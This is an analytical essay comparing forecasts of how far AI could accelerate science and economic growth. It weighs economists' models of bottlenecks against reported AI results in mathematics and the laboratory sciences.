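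He and Tonetti work out what would happen if AI did everything that a remote worker with a computer can do, in unlimited amounts. They assume that such work earns about a third of national income. Output would then be multiplied by (1/(1 − 1/3))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity. It would rise by 19% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5, and would be 3.4 times as large at 0.75.

They also simulate future growth. If AI continues the pattern of earlier automation, American growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Actual incomes can't be infinite, so the model must fail before then, but the result shows how much growth depends on the last few tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3,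 unlimited automation of 95% of tasks makes output only 3.6 times as large, while automating the other 5% as well removes the limit.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) endorses Jones's argument for slow growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because it predicts earlier automation than Jones assumes. Both forecasts could follow from the same formula, with different assumptions about how long the weak links will last.

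History gives some support to people who expect AI to find ways round these limits. Charles Jones and Tonetti estimate how much American productivity would have grown if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. In their main estimate, at least 87% of the growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears. The figure is rough because they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when. It also falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1. Still, it suggests that most of the growth came from giving machines new tasks. If the same is true of science, a robot that can do one more step of an experiment may be worth more than a large improvement in an AI's reasoning.

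### What each forecast assumes

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that AI's total research effort is growing about 25-fold a year, while human effort grows by 4%. Because discoveries get harder to find and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, they calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold by the end of the decade. In their conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers.

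They accept that experiments and equipment would slow progress, so they round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten. That correction works only if thinking can replace experiments fairly easily. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 with equal weights, 1,000 times as much thinking gives 1.998 times the progress and 10,000 times as much gives 1.9998, so no amount of extra thinking would be enough.

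MacAskill and Moorhouse have better replies than this correction. One is that abundant thinking would make it profitable to build more laboratories and robots, which would directly increase the number of experiments. If thinking and experiments both grow tenfold, so does progress, whatever the elasticity.

They also argue that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could provide a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. But their list of what happened between 1925 and 2025 includes penicillin, jet aircraft, nuclear power and mobile phones. A century of progress without anything like these would be much less useful than the last one. Benjamin Jones adds that slow progress in one field can limit the benefits of progress in others, just as it can with tasks. A person cured of cancer can still die of heart disease, so lifespans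 depend heavily on the diseases that medicine is slowest to cure.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, and reject the idea that it is a superintelligent species. In slides on the same work, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, developing it into products, and spreading those products among users. A model can do well on tests long before anyone has built something useful with it. This forecast depends less on the elasticity than the others do, because even if an AI could discover drugs by thought alone, regulators, hospitals and factories would adopt them at their own pace.

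In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI could even slow scientific progress. The numbers of researchers and papers have grown exponentially without a matching increase in breakthroughs, and universities reward scientists for publishing more, which AI makes easier. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* makes a similar point about Amodei's country of geniuses: the world has already added a great many researchers. But most of those researchers needed salaries, training and laboratories, so their record is a better guide to the effects of slow growth in research than to those of a sudden fall in the cost of thinking.

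In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to make American science and engineering twice as productive and effective in ten years. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), it will connect AI and supercomputers with the scientific instruments of 17 national laboratories. Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year. Doubling is also the most that unlimited thinking could achieve at an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, so the mission could succeed even if bottlenecks are severe.

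The target looks more ambitious when compared with the historical trend. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that American research productivity, measured as economic growth per unit of research effort, halves about every 13 years. If that trend continued, productivity would fall by 41% in a decade. If it doubled instead, it would end the decade 3.4 times as high as the trend implies.

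However, the mission may define productivity differently. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that the mission's director, Darío Gil, named AI models built for science among the most important measures of success. Such models could exist without making research more productive. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* argues that Congress should require the mission to set concrete goals.

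Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that he still expected the country of geniuses within a few years (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei*). But he distinguished between how fast AI improves and how fast its benefits spread. According to a summary by Founderboat (2026), he asked how long it would take to cure everyone once the AI existed, and said that polio still exists 50 years after the vaccine. The first polio vaccine dates from 1955, so the delay is actually over 70 years.

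He also said that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought computers for a country of geniuses in mid-2027 and the country arrived in mid-2028. His concern implies that he is not certain of the date to within a year. If the country arrives in 2027 or 2028, the progress he forecasts in biology should be complete sometime between 2032 and 2038.

In terms of the formula, Amodei expects thinking to be a poor substitute for experiments at first, but later expects AI to reduce the number of experiments science needs. Some critics think his forecast is too cautious, because an AI that can find ways round bottlenecks might find them quickly. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

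MacAskill and Moorhouse describe one way round these limits. AIs would design robots and manage the people who build the first ones, and the robots would then build factories, laboratories and more robots. Mass production would lower costs, as it has for solar panels, whose price has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976. This is a plausible way to get more experiments, though solar panel prices took nearly 50 years to fall that far. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first robots.

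### AI's results in mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, guiding the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

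The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP appeared three days after Alpöge's. A day later, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). Multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers therefore takes about n^2.25 operations, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in schools. But P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open in early December, according to Quanta Magazine.

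Mathematics suits AI because a computer can easily check the answers, as Zitnik and colleagues pointed out, and because one correct proof is enough, however many attempts fail.

These results are strong evidence that AI can supply excellent thinking in huge amounts. They provide almost no evidence about how well that thinking can replace experiments, because pure mathematics requires hardly any experiments. In the formula, a is close to 1 for mathematics, so progress increases with the amount of thinking at almost any elasticity.

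AI's recent advances in mathematics count against forecasts that assumed it would be slow to affect research at all. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) discusses a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise GDP by at most 0.9% over ten years. Acemoglu left out AI's effects on the process of science because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within the decade. In mathematics, such advances came within two years. His GDP estimate could still be right, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does little for the economy.

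Agrawal and colleagues divide research into choosing a question, having an idea, designing a test and carrying it out. In March 2026 they assumed that for about ten years AI would struggle to match human judgement, especially where data are scarce. The Riemann proof shows that AI can do a great deal once people have supplied a question and an approach, but it doesn't refute this assumption, because the question was 167 years old and Alpöge helped to choose the approach.

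Their formula is more optimistic than their warnings about bottlenecks. It multiplies the productivity of the four stages, so becoming ten times better at one stage makes the whole process ten times as productive. This corresponds to an elasticity of 1, where there is no ceiling. If, as they say is possible, clinical trials or other tests limit the other stages, the formula overstates what AI could achieve by improving only the earlier ones.

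### A limit, a lag or less effort?

By December 2026, AI had produced nothing comparable in the laboratory sciences. Its recent results there included a cheaper way to make a protein, an enzyme system whose function is unknown, two superconductors that work only at very low temperatures, and a drug, rentosertib, that was still in trials. AlphaFold was a greater achievement than any of these, but it was trained on decades of laboratory measurements.

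Part of the difference is a lag. Insilico chose rentosertib's target in 2019 and hopes for approval in 2030. A drug project that started with the best models of late 2026 and took equally long would finish in about 2037. We would expect no approved drug from those models yet whether or not they can speed up medicine, so the lack of one is almost no evidence either way.

AI companies have also put less effort into laboratory science. A computer can mark millions of attempts at mathematics or programming during training, which made those subjects an obvious place to start. Periodic Labs began only in 2025, and Anthropic set up its biology laboratory in 2026. But companies put less effort into laboratory science partly because each test costs more, and that limit will remain when they spend more on it.

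If slow experiments were the only obstacle, AI should have done much more for superconductivity, where a test takes hours, than for drugs, which need years of trials. It hasn't, so something else must also be limiting progress. Researchers may lack, for example, a reliable theory or enough automated laboratories, or there may be no room-temperature superconductor to find.

At Ginkgo, the last three rounds of experiments took half as long as the first three, although the reaction was no faster. The people and machines around the reaction got faster, so the extra time in the early rounds looks like a lag. Periodic's scientists had more data than they could interpret, which suggests they were short of thinking rather than experiments. In AI research, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best expert to reach the same results in TasteVal, so better thinking replaced some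 experiments.

In materials science and much of laboratory biology, the evidence points mostly to a lag and too little effort. Diseases that take years to develop also place a real limit on how soon anyone can know that a treatment works. Amodei's forecast allows time for some waits of this kind, but not for many one after another.

### Observations that would favour each forecast

The forecasts differ enough for future results to favour some over others:

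| Forecast | Main assumption | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse: a century in a decade | Thinking replaces experiments, or leads to many more of them | Laboratory sciences keep accelerating after AI matches human researchers |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: normal technology | Products and institutions set the pace | AI makes many discoveries, but useful products appear only slightly faster |
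| Genesis Mission: double in a decade | AI and better-connected laboratories help steadily | The cost of comparable results halves by 2035 |
| Amodei: 50 to 100 years of biology in five to ten | AI soon finds ways to need fewer or faster experiments | Major discoveries come about ten times as often, and far more drugs succeed in trials |
| Critics who expect faster progress | Robots quickly remove physical bottlenecks | Robots build and run new laboratories with very few people |

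National income would be a poor early guide to how far automation will go. In Charles Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on past automation, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or people must always do some. The paths differ enormously only after that.

Counting discoveries would be faster. Amodei puts the usual rate in biology at about one major discovery a year. If discoveries arrive at random, the chance of five or more in a single year is about 0.4% at that rate, and 97% at ten a year. One year's count could therefore nearly settle whether the rate had risen tenfold. Detecting a rise to two a year would take about eight years of counting, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the increase. Major discoveries can also take a long time to recognise. Biologists took 20 years to learn what CRISPR's repeats were for, so nobody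 may know until long after 2030 how many major discoveries people and AIs made that year.

Research budgets could give an earlier indication of whether the elasticity is above or below 1. As thinking gets cheaper, its share of spending should fall if the elasticity is below 1, because laboratories soon have as much thinking as they can use and need to buy more experiments. If the elasticity is above 1, the share should rise as laboratories use thinking in place of experiments.

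Benjamin Jones suggests measuring the elasticity directly, by varying the inputs to a set of research tasks and seeing how the results change. An autonomous laboratory could do this by giving some projects ten times as much AI reasoning and others ten times as many robots. If the extra robots helped far more, the laboratory would probably be close to the limit of what thinking alone can do.
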